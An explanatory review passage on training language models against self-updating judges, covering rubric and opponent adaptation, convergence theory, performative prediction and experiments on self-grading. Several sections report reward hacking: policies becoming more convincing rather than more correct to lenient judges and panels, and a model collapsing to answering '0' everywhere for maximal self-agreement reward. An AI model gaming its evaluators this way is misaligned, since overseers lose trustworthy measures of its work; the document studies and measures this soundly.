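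The new labels come from the original human comparisons, which were used to train one policy to write good answers and another to write bad ones. No one has to compare the new answers, but the labels are right only if each policy writes the kind of answer it was trained to write. Steering the good policy toward low scores could produce answers that are actually bad. The reward model's low scores would then be right, and training it to treat those answers as good would add an error. Pathmanathan and Huang used GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 to check how often the policies wrote the intended kind of answer, and they suggest that people could label the examples REFORM finds.

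The robustness tests padded answers with extra words or repeated, misspelled or capitalized harmful words. On average, these changes reduced the reward models' accuracy less after REFORM, although the model became slightly more sensitive to capitalization. Accuracy on unaltered answers fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Each test had only 512 pairs, so the drops amount to three and nine pairs and could be due to chance.

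REFORM runs its search before policy training begins, so the search doesn't adapt as the policy changes. Developers could repeat the search between rounds, but the human preferences behind the labels would stay the same.

### Updating written grading criteria

Some judges score answers against written criteria, often called a rubric. For a math problem, the criteria might be the right equations, a valid method and a correct result. Developers can change how such a judge scores answers by rewriting the criteria, without retraining the model that applies them.

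*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a method of this kind, called RACE. The 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B both answers prompts and writes the criteria, and a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model does the scoring. Training alternates between answering prompts and writing criteria.

The timing of the switch between tasks matters because the training algorithm compares each answer's score with its group's average, so the policy learns nothing from a group whose eight answers all get the same score. Chen and colleagues first tested a fixed schedule that switched tasks every 50 steps. In checks through step 800, between 27% and 32% of groups had identical scores, but by step 1,000 the share was 44%.

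Answers can get identical scores because they are nearly the same or because the criteria don't capture their differences. RACE separates the two cases by measuring how much the answers differ in wording and meaning.

| Scores in the group | Answers in the group | What RACE does |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly different | Any | Trains the policy on them |
| Nearly the same | Much alike | Skips the group |
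| Nearly the same | Different | Skips the group, but saves its highest- and lowest-scoring answers for training the criteria |

RACE pauses policy training when many groups of answers have high, nearly equal scores, since the policy can learn little from them. By default, the threshold starts at 40% of groups, measured as a running average. RACE then trains the model to write better criteria, and resumes policy training when the average reward for the criteria over five steps is no more than 0.005 above that of the previous five. It adjusts both thresholds to keep policy phases near 25 steps and criteria phases near 12. Policy phases shortened from an average of 27.0 steps in the first half of training to 21.4 in the second, as scores bunched together sooner.

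The reward for new criteria depends on how well they separate a saved pair. If $m_{\text{old}}$ is the gap between the two answers' scores under the old criteria and $m$ is the gap under the new ones, the reward is

$$\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\ 0.05)},$$

limited to between −1 and 1. With an old gap of 0.10, a new gap of 0.08 earns 0.8, and reversing the order by 0.05 earns −0.5.

The old criteria therefore decide which answer should win, even though RACE saved the pair because those criteria barely distinguished between the answers in the group. If the scores were tied, a fixed rule picks the winner. New criteria lose reward when they correct a mistaken order. Because the reward is capped at 1, they also earn the maximum just by matching an old gap of 0.05 or more.

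Yet the criteria did become more specific. For a problem about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the fixed schedule produced a criterion that required the correct maximum area, while RACE's version required 144 square units. The share of criteria with a concrete expected value rose from 10.1% to 18.0% during training. A small judge that might not solve the problem can still check for 144, so the criteria can transfer knowledge from the larger model to the judge. If the larger model gets the problem wrong, the judge will reward the wrong answer.

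Across eight tests of reasoning, knowledge and programming, RACE averaged 73.0% and the fixed schedule averaged 71.3%, with RACE ahead on every test. When the researchers kept RACE's sorting of groups but returned to a fixed schedule, the average was again 71.3%, so the timing of the switches seems important. The gain also depended on RACE's settings, as the average fell to 71.4% when the researchers either shortened the target phases or aimed to skip fewer groups.

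The criteria were also poor at ranking answers in general, scoring 49.2% on RewardBench 2, compared with 86.4% for an ordinary reward model. Yet the policy trained with that reward model averaged only 63.5% on the eight tests, well below RACE. A judge's accuracy on a fixed benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to how useful its scores are to a particular policy.

### Changing the opponent instead of the judge

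Comparisons can also stop being informative when the opponent is a much weaker model, because nearly all of the policy's answers win and get the same reward. *Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, February 2026) deals with this by changing the model that the policy is compared with. The judge, a prompted 14-billion-parameter model, stays the same.

Each answer scores 1 if the judge prefers it to the opponent's answer and 0 otherwise. The method gives the policy and three opponents Elo ratings, updates the policy's rating as it wins and loses, and favors opponents whose ratings are similar to the policy's. The probability of choosing an opponent is proportional to $e^{-|\Delta R|/T}$, where $\Delta R$ is the difference in ratings and $T$ controls how strongly the method favors similar ratings. The policy started at 1350 and the opponents at 1400, 1700 and 2000. With $T$ at 200, the opponents'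 initial probabilities are about 79%, 18% and 4%. The method chooses the stronger opponents more often as the policy's rating rises.

Over 500 steps, the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.6% to 38.0%. Training against a single opponent from the same pool gave between 34.3% and 35.8%, and training with an ordinary reward model gave 37.4%. On MT-Bench, however, the policy's score rose from 7.84 to 8.04 by step 300 but then fell to 7.82.

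Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall to a decline in Qwen3-8B, the main opponent at that stage. But Qwen3-8B could not have changed, because they had generated and stored all the opponents' answers before training. The figures they cite for its decline are the scores of another policy trained only against Qwen3-8B. That policy also improved and then got worse, which fits overoptimization against the fixed judge.

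The judge had exploitable weaknesses. When experts rated two pieces of creative writing one point apart on a five-point scale, it chose the higher-rated one only 55% of the time, and with a three-point difference, only 64% of the time. A stronger opponent can make the judge's verdicts more varied but not more accurate.

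## Does theory show that a self-updating judge settles, and on what?

When a judge and a policy keep changing in response to each other, training may settle, cycle or drift. A judge has settled when another round of training would barely change its judgments, but those judgments may still be wrong. For example, if a judge prefers longer answers with complete confidence and its policy writes only long ones, training on those answers may leave the judge unchanged.

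Most of the relevant theorems are about whether a self-updating judge settles. Some researchers describe such results as showing better alignment or performance, so it is important to check what each theorem proves.

### A guarantee for self-rewarding

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, try to explain why self-rewarding models improve instead of collapsing. Their judge is much simpler than the one in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, which wrote a justification and a score. Here the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model would write it:

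$$r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y|x).$$

An answer with 50% probability has a reward of about −0.7, and one with 5% probability has about −3. In each round, the model writes $n$ pairs of answers, and a loss similar to DPO's trains the next version to reflect the difference in reward within each pair. A KL penalty keeps the new version close to the current one. The new version then supplies the rewards for the next round.

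The analysis depends on how confident the model is in its favorite answer to each prompt, meaning the one it is most likely to write. Fu and colleagues summarize this with a "policy condition number", the average of one divided by the favorite's probability:

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\,|\,x)}\right].$$

A model that is certain of every answer has a condition number of 1. If its most likely answer has a probability of 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.01 on the other half, the condition number is 51, mostly because of the prompts where the model is least certain.

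The paper's first theorem shows that a single round can fail when the model starts out unsure, meaning that the new model gives its own favorite answer a probability of 50% or less. In the hardest cases, this happens on a share of prompts at least on the order of $\sqrt{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|/n}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models. If $\kappa_0\log|\Pi|$ is about as large as $n$, no method can reliably succeed in one round. The proof uses an artificial problem in which most prompts reveal nothing and the possible answers are almost equally likely, so ordinary prompts may be much easier.

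The main theorem covers $T$ rounds:

$$F_T \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right], \qquad q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}}.$$

Here $F_T$ is the share of prompts on which the final model gives its most likely response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. The symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The second term in the brackets is the effect of a poor start, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. When $n = 10{,}000$ and $c = 0.01$, each round divides it by about 3.3. The first term doesn't shrink with more rounds, but more examples per round reduce the whole bound.

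Fu and colleagues conclude that early rounds make the model consistent with itself, after which it learns efficiently from more data. They argue that this fits experiments in which self-rewarding brings quick gains that then level off.

### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem needs three assumptions. The first, realizability, is that in each round, training can produce a model that exactly solves that round's objective. The second is that the minimum confidence $c$, the lowest probability any version of the model assigns to its most likely response on any prompt, is above zero. The third is that the margin $\gamma$, the smallest difference in log-probability between the most likely response and the second most likely, is also above zero.

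Realizability is a standard idealization, but the other two assumptions make the bound very weak for long answers. If a model's most likely next word never has a probability above 95%, no 500-word answer can have a probability above about 7 in a trillion. With $c$ that small, $n$ would have to exceed 100 billion for the bound to be informative. The margin causes a similar problem, because two answers that differ by a comma can be almost equally likely.

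The exponential improvement also matters less than it seems. Since $c$ is the lowest confidence in any round, including the start, $1/c$ is at least as large as the starting average $\kappa_0$. The second term in the brackets therefore never exceeds the first, so eliminating it can at most halve the bound. If Fu and colleagues measured $c$ over later rounds only, the exponential decay would matter more, but they would be assuming that later versions are reasonably confident, which is much of what they set out to explain.

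A later theorem applies the same argument to linear softmax models, which calculate an answer's probability from a weighted sum of $d$ features, and gives a bound that grows roughly as $d^{3/2}$. With 4,096 features, that factor is about 262,000, and $n$ would have to be in the tens of billions to offset it. If most of the variation among answers lies along a few directions, the bound depends on $\log n$ instead of $d$, which is a much milder dependence. Fu and colleagues say they cannot yet extend their guarantees to full Transformers, the networks behind current language models.

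Even a much tighter bound would not show that the answers are right, because the theorem measures only a model's confidence in its own top answer. A model that was confident in a wrong answer to every prompt would fully satisfy it.

### What each round does to an answer's probability

The ideal case, with unlimited data and perfect training, shows this more directly. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy multiplies each answer's current probability by an exponential of its reward. When the reward is itself a log-probability, this raises the probability to a power. In Fu and colleagues' main statement of the objective, $\beta$ divides the KL penalty instead of multiplying it, which gives

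$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) = \frac{\pi_t(y|x)^{1+\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_t(y'|x)^{1+\beta}}.$$

When $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. Their squares are 0.36 and 0.16, so the first answer's probability rises to 0.69. It reaches 0.84 after the second round and 0.96 after the third, whether that answer is right or wrong.

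Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, so the answer to each prompt converges on the first model's favorite. If the favorite is right on 70% of such prompts, average accuracy starts at 54%, reaches 68% after three rounds and approaches 70%. If it is right on only 30%, accuracy falls from 46% toward 30%. Self-rewarding can therefore improve a model without new evidence, but it makes the model worse if its favorites are usually wrong.

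Fu and colleagues' proof uses the more common convention in which $\beta$ multiplies the penalty, so the power is $1+1/\beta$. The two conventions agree when $\beta$ is 1. The theorem requires $\beta$ to be no larger than about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which under the proof's convention means almost no KL penalty. With $n$ at 10,000 and $\beta$ at 0.01, the power is 101, and the answer at 0.60 becomes practically certain in one round. In the ideal case, then, later rounds change little under the theorem's settings.

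This calculation treats each exact text as a separate answer. Suppose a model reaches the right result through three differently worded solutions, each with probability 0.20, and a wrong result through one solution with probability 0.40. The model is right 60% of the time, but squaring the probabilities reduces this to 43% after one round and 16% after two, because the wrong solution is the single most likely text. Rewarding the result that appears most often in a sample would avoid this mistake, since it counts the three correct solutions together.

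However, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that majority voting still sharpens the model's existing preferences, as do several rewards based on confidence. Whether training helps depends on how well the model's initial confidence matches correctness. The paper explicitly excludes general self-rewarding judges, such as Yuan and colleagues', from its analysis.

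### When prompts affect one another

These calculations treat each prompt separately, but the model uses the same network weights for every prompt. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) analyzes the possible effects of this sharing in a simplified model. Each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, and training rewards agreement with the majority of three samples. The answer to each problem depends on its own parameter and on one shared by all the problems, such as a general tendency to answer "yes".

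Each problem's own parameter receives only $1/N$ of the training signal, so a larger training set makes individual problems sharpen more slowly. The shared parameter collects the signal from all of them. While most answers have probabilities between about 0.21 and 0.79, a small accidental tendency toward one answer grows. If the individual problems take too long to become confident, this tendency reverses the ones that initially favored the other answer. The critical number of problems is roughly

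$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/b)}{\lambda^2 G},$$

where $b$ is the size of the accidental tendency, $\lambda$ measures how strongly each problem depends on the shared parameter, and $G$ is larger when the model starts out less confident. If the favorites start at 0.60, $G$ is about 0.70. With $b$ at 0.01 and $\lambda$ at 0.1, values chosen for illustration, $N_c$ is about 660.

Above that number, every problem ends with the same answer, and the model can lose correct answers it originally favored. Ding confirmed the mechanism in a small Transformer, where removing the shared direction prevented this collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back. Training on many prompts may therefore turn out worse than a single-prompt result suggests.

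### Why sharpening can still help

The answer a model rates highest may be much better than the ones it usually writes. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) define sharpening as any training that moves a model toward the answers it rates highest. They suggest that sharpening works by bringing out hidden knowledge.

A language model writes one word at a time, and choosing the most likely next word at each step doesn't always produce the most likely complete answer. Finding that answer can require searching an enormous number of possibilities, while calculating the probability of a given answer is easy. A model can therefore be used to identify a likely answer that it would have trouble producing. Sharpening does the search during training and trains the model to write the result directly.

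The search works only if good answers turn up often enough. If the best answer has a probability of 1%, the model needs about 460 samples for a 99% chance of writing it at least once. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples must grow in proportion to the average of 1/p, where p is the favorite's probability. This average is the same quantity as Fu and colleagues' condition number. Deliberate exploration can avoid the need for this many samples in some simply structured models.

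Huang and colleagues tested whether the most likely answer is also a good one, using seven models and six sets of questions. They drew 50 answers to each question and kept the most likely. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and question set they tried, and correct answers tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones. The advantage was less consistent over a stronger baseline, choosing the most likely word at each step. Training Phi-3.5-Mini on the selected answers improved on that baseline by 19% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but by only 2% on grade-school math. In some cases, drawing more samples lowered accuracy because the most likely answers were short and skipped the reasoning.

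### Judges that reason in words

Huang and colleagues note that a judge that writes a score fits their definition of sharpening, though they didn't test one. With the usual KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$, the ideal update multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, where $r$ is now the score the model writes. These scores can rank answers differently from the policy's probabilities. Suppose the policy gives the right answer a probability of 0.40 and the wrong one 0.60, but the judge scores the right answer one point higher. With $\beta$ at 1 and the scores unchanged, the right answer's probability rises to 0.64 after one round and 0.83 after two. If the judge instead scored the wrong answer one point higher, that answer's probability would rise from 0.60 to 0.80 in one round.

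A judge that reasons can prefer a different answer from the one the policy finds most likely, which the log-probability reward never does in the ideal case. Fu and colleagues' guarantee doesn't extend to such a judge. In their setup, a policy that becomes more confident in an answer automatically rewards it more. Training on answers can change written verdicts in less predictable ways, and the theorem doesn't model that change. As in their setup, the policy moves toward whatever the judge scores highest, and the update never compares those scores with the truth.

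*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how useful a model's judging is by the generation-verification gap, the improvement in average quality from using the model's own verdicts to filter its answers. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and approves 80% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. About 71% of the approved answers are correct, so the gap is 11 percentage points. If the model approved 80% of correct and wrong answers alike, the gap would be zero, however confident its verdicts were.

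The gap varied greatly by task. On factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, it stayed below one point for four Qwen-2 models, although the largest answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues' explanation is that checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. The largest model solved only 9% of small sudoku puzzles, but using its own verdicts to select answers added 17 points. The smaller models gained almost nothing, even though checking a finished puzzle only requires looking for repeated numbers. These are 2024 models, so the size at which judging becomes useful has probably changed. A current model without access to sources would still struggle to check a fact it doesn't know.

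When Song and colleagues repeated the process on grade-school math, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models became more likely to find a right answer when given a few attempts but less likely when given many. The researchers suspect that training had converged on wrong answers to some questions. Once all the answers to a question agree, the judge has nothing to choose between, so the process stops without correcting the remaining errors.

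A shrinking gap is therefore an ambiguous sign. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) describes self-improvement as driven by a similar gap, but uses the model's uncertainty to measure both its writing and its judging. By that measure, a model can appear to improve by becoming more certain of its mistakes.

Theory is clearer about where training settles when the judge stays fixed. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyzes a simple statistical model that repeatedly retrains on its own output after a verifier has filtered it. The model converges to what the paper calls the verifier's "knowledge center". A stricter verifier changes how quickly the model gets there but not where it ends up, and early gains last only if the verifier is unbiased. Updating the judge can change where the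 model ends up, but the updates need information about which direction is right.

### Can self-judging add information about human preferences?

One argument says that a model's own verdicts can't be such a source. It relies on the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. Let $W$ stand for what people prefer, $M$ for the trained model and $S$ for the labels it generates. If the labels depend on people's preferences only through the model, then

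$$I(S;W) \le I(M;W),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose nothing in a model's training indicates whether a company's customers prefer brief or detailed replies. The model can compare replies a million times and choose one style consistently, but its choices will contain no evidence about those customers.

The argument also applies to a separate reward model that does its own labeling of the policy's answers. SAVE's minimax argument doesn't overcome this objection, because a difficult answer from the policy comes without evidence of whether people would like it.

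The inequality is correct, but it counts information as present even when extracting it would take an impractical amount of work. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that computation can create information for an observer with limited computing time. For example, a pseudorandom number generator turns a short seed into a long sequence that such an observer can't predict, although the seed and the program determine every digit.

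The same reasoning applies to judging. A model may have learned that people want correct arithmetic and still give a high score to an answer saying that 17 × 24 is 418. If it works through the multiplication, it gets 408 and can correct the score without any new information about what people value. Training on the corrected score can make the next judgment faster and more reliable.

How much a model can settle by computation alone therefore depends on the question. In mathematics, the axioms determine which proofs are valid, so a model with enough computing time could in principle settle many disputes without asking anyone. But if it has no evidence about a particular audience, it cannot work out which of two equally accurate jokes that audience will find funnier, however long it reasons.

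The inequality also sets only an upper limit. Self-training may fail to bring out information already in the model, and it can destroy information, as when a model stops producing correct but rare answers. The limit no longer applies once training uses evidence from an outside check.

### Retraining on data that the last judge shaped

Iterated RLHF does bring in outside information through new human comparisons. It also has a feedback loop, because each reward model influences which answers people compare next. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of such loops. In one of its examples, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

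Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the data that result from using a model with parameters $\theta$. For a reward model, these would be people's comparisons of answers from the policy trained against it. Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data that the last one produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on an example $z$. A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. A stable reward model fits people's comparisons of its own policy's answers as well as any available reward model could, so retraining has no reason to change it.

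Whether retraining reaches a stable point depends on how strongly the data react. Let $s$ be the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model's parameters. Let $m$ be the minimum curvature of the loss, which describes how firmly the data determine the best model, and let $L$ limit how quickly the loss's gradient can change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

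$$s < \frac{m}{L}.$$

Each round then multiplies the distance to that point by at most $sL/m$. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold.

Retraining can go back and forth forever when each update changes the data too much. Suppose a reward model slightly favors long answers, and the policy learns to write extremely long ones. Labelers reject them, so the next reward model favors short answers, and the policy becomes so terse that labelers want more detail again. Each reward model scores the previous policy's answers accurately but misjudges those of the next policy.

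Wolf and colleagues cited this theorem for iterated RLHF, but their KL penalty was so weak that their policies could violate its condition. For an ideally trained policy, raising one answer's score by 0.1 multiplies its odds against another answer by $e^{0.1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. This factor is about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and $e^{1000}$ at their value of 0.0001. Real training stops long before reaching that ideal, but a weak penalty still lets small changes in the judge cause large changes in the answers.

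The theorem gives no guarantee for neural networks, because their loss lacks the required curvature. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses that the guarantee disappears if any one of the conditions fails, though retraining may still settle in practice. The theory also assumes that a given judge always leads to the same data. This is reasonable for iterated RLHF when developers restart the policy from the same point in each round, but poor when they continue from the last policy, because its answers depend on every earlier judge.

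Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that using data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge for a wider class of problems. They also observed faster convergence in tests. This may partly explain why pooling comparisons from all rounds worked best for Wolf and colleagues.

### Why a stable judge need not be the best one

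A stable model is the best fit to the data it produces, but another model might fit its own data even better. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. In one version, the probability of heads is $0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2\theta$ and the model predicts $0.5 + \theta$. Retraining settles at $\theta = 0.25$, where the prediction and the true probability are both 75%. The average squared error is slightly lower at $\theta = 0.33$. There the model predicts 83% when the true probability is 77%, but its higher prediction makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

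Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the stable and optimal models are close together when the data react only weakly to the model. They can be far apart when the reaction is stronger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases where the condition for convergence holds and retraining reliably reaches the one stable point, which is the worst possible model by this measure.

Even the optimal reward model in this sense may be undesirable. It has the lowest error on comparisons of its own policy's answers, but a policy can make those comparisons easy to predict without making its answers useful. For example, a reward model that has learned labelers' shared bias toward confident answers can be stable and predict their choices very accurately. The theory also takes the policy's response to the judge as given and ignores any incentive the policy might have to influence later judges.

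Stability is even weaker evidence of accuracy when the reward model supplies its own labels. In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, labels sampled from the reward model's own predictions did not correct it on average. With unlimited data of that kind, every possible reward model is a stable point, including one that ranks every pair backward.

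## What happens in experiments when a model trains against its own judgments?

Theory shows that a self-updating judge can settle on wrong answers as easily as on right ones. Experiments can measure how often this happens by using tasks with known answers, as long as those answers stay out of training. Some self-judging models learned to approve nearly all their own answers without becoming more accurate, while others improved, at least for a while. The judge changed along with the policy in some of these experiments and stayed fixed in others, which matters for working out what caused a collapse.

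### A hidden check on a model that grades itself

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested self-judging on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. In each round, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. It scored each answer from 0 to 1 without a reference solution, with 0.5 or higher counting as a pass. DPO then trained the model on pairs of answers to the same question, treating the passing answer as preferred and the failing one as rejected. Because the same model wrote and scored the answers, every update changed the judge as well as the policy.

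To imitate a model at the limit of its ability without changing the task, Zhou turned off the policy's reasoning mode and made it reply in a short, fixed format. This held its accuracy near 20% on problems it could mostly solve when it reasoned.

To measure true accuracy, Zhou compared the final answers with the dataset's answer key. The key was not used in training, and neither the policy nor the judge saw it. On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers that passed rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs of two rounds each. Accuracy barely changed, from 21% to 20%. In runs of five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy stayed roughly flat.

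A rising pass rate could mean that the answers had become more convincing or that the judge had become more lenient. To separate the two, Zhou had a frozen copy of the original model judge wrong answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, so changes in the policy were enough to raise the pass rate. The wrong answers that passed were shorter on average after training, which rules out a simple preference for longer answers as the cause.

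The judge's error rates before training may explain how this happened. It passed about 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. Since four out of five answers were wrong, about 72% of the answers that passed were wrong. Most of the winners in the DPO pairs were therefore probably wrong answers that the judge had passed.

As a control, Zhou repeated the training with pairs chosen by the answer key instead of the judge. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so DPO alone did not cause the inflation. But accuracy rose by only three points in this short run, even with perfect labels, so the flat accuracy under self-judging is weak evidence that self-judging prevents learning.

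When Zhou used Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, inflation appeared in only three of five runs. The pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in those three and did not rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same in all five.

### How far can the pass rate exceed accuracy?

Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $t$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The pass rate $p$ is

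$$p = a\,t + (1-a)\,f,$$

and subtracting the accuracy gives the gap:

$$p - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t).$$

The first term on the right-hand side counts wrong answers that pass, and the second counts correct answers that fail. In one of Zhou's runs, accuracy after training was about 0.20, and the judge accepted 97% of correct answers and 91% of wrong ones. The pass rate was therefore about 0.20 × 0.97 + 0.80 × 0.91 = 0.92, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy was about 0.72.

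The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything. Then $t$ and $f$ are both 1, and the gap equals the policy's error rate, $1-a$. If the policy is 20% accurate, the gap cannot exceed 0.80. This limit holds for any judge because no pass rate can exceed 100%, although Zhou presents it as a falsifiable prediction that held in every setting. In the experiments, self-judging came close to the limit when the policy was usually wrong.

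When the policy could reason step by step, its accuracy started at 76% to 88%, and the gap after training was only 0.09 to 0.13. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the model answered correctly 89% of the time and its judge scored it slightly too low.

The gap can be small even when the judge is bad at spotting mistakes. In one run with reasoning, the policy started at 84% accuracy, and after training the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers. The gap was small because there were few wrong answers to accept. The same judge could badly overrate the policy on harder problems.

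Zhou suggests a warning sign that developers can calculate before training by multiplying the policy's error rate by the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. This requires some questions with known answers. The result ranked the tested settings fairly well. For example, Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, and its pass rate rose less.

### Why other judges accepted the same mistakes

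Zhou tested the policy's wrong answers on judges that took no part in training and never changed. These judges accepted more of the wrong answers after training than before, which suggests the policy had learned more than the quirks of its own judge. The acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 76% to 92% for Gemma 3 12B, and from 57% to 77% for Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the policy's own family.

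A panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, which passed an answer only if all three accepted it, did only a little better. It accepted about 44% of wrong answers before training. After training, it accepted 55% in one run and an average of 65% over three runs. In the first of these runs, all three members accepted the policy's new, wrong answer on 117 questions where none had accepted its earlier answer.

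Zhou's explanation is that a judge without a reference answer scores how plausible an answer looks, and that different judges find similar answers plausible. Zhou proves that if all the judges respond to the same signal, no rule for combining their votes can reject the wrong answers that convince them all, unless the rule sometimes treats a judge's acceptance as a reason to reject an answer.

Shared mistakes account for only part of the panel's failure, though. In the first run, the panel accepted 55% of wrong answers, and it would still have accepted 47% if the three judges had made independent mistakes. Most of the failure came from the leniency of each judge, and a panel of stricter judges might have done considerably better.

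Training directly against the panel of three judges did not help. The policy learned to satisfy all three at once, and the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a 14-billion-parameter judge outside the panel also rose, from 56% to 85%.

### Making the judge commit to an answer first

Instructing the judge to solve the problem independently and reject when uncertain helped only a little, and the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's, and passed the policy's answer only if the two matched. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers. The policy's answer was visible to the judge in both cases.

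Zhou concludes that a finished answer sways a judge that has not yet settled on its own. A judge that solves a problem independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers it accepts cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems without seeing the policy's answers, so the limit is about 7%. The judge that accepted 71.9% therefore cannot have been comparing the policy's answers with its own independent answers.

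Extra reasoning may account for some of the improvement. In the Gemma experiments, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, or word fragments, while the judge that solved problems unaided had its reasoning mode on and could write 2,048. If the main experiment used similar limits, the judges it compared differed in how much they could reason as well as in the order of their steps.

But reasoning alone doesn't seem to be enough. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared separately trained 1.7-billion-parameter judges that did and did not reason before giving a verdict. Policies trained against either kind eventually earned very high rewards. When a much larger model graded the same policies, the scores of those trained with non-reasoning judges had fallen very low. The scores of those trained with reasoning judges also declined, though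 they peaked higher and fell less.

The independent solution was also tested as a training reward, and it prevented inflation. Over three runs, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. However, the policy's accuracy again stayed roughly flat.

Having the judge commit to its own solution first works only if the judge can solve the task and the answer is short enough to match exactly. In a programming test, a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a judge chose among them. When the model judged its own programs, the chosen programs' pass rate exceeded their true success rate by 59 percentage points. Committing to a solution first raised this gap to 64 points, because the model's own solutions were mostly wrong. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, committing first lowered the gap from 38 points to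 23.

In the math experiment, the judge could solve problems that the policy couldn't, but only because Zhou had turned off the policy's reasoning. If both could reason equally well, comparing their answers would mostly test whether two attempts by the same model agree.

### Rewarding the most common answer

Some methods use agreement among a model's own answers as the whole reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was the most common one in the group and 0 otherwise. Because the solutions came from the model being trained, the standard for a right answer changed after every update, even though there was no separate judge.

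At its best, the model averaged about twice its starting accuracy on three sets of competition problems it had not trained on. With two of the three training sets, its best accuracy roughly matched that from training on the correct answers. With the third, DAPO, which has about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of what training on correct answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. Accuracy also collapsed when the model trained for more than two passes over one of the easier sets.

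Meanwhile, the model's reward jumped to almost its maximum. It had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. A model that answers "0" to everything always agrees with itself, so it earns a perfect reward without solving anything. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that did almost exactly this, giving "0" as its final answer even after correct reasoning. That paper's own method also uses rephrased versions of each question, and training stayed stable. Rephrasing makes accidental agreement less likely, but a model that answered "0" to every version would still earn the full reward.

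Majority voting works even though, on a single prompt, it only strengthens the model's existing favorite answer. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the prompts' effects on one another matter more than each prompt's effect on itself. They estimated that in a batch of 64 to 128 prompts, a prompt's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answers.

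Wrong labels do little harm if they push the model in unrelated directions, because the pushes partly cancel. Suppose 64 wrong labels each push it by one unit. The pushes add up to about $\sqrt{64}$, or 8 units, if their directions are unrelated, compared with 64 units if they all point the same way.

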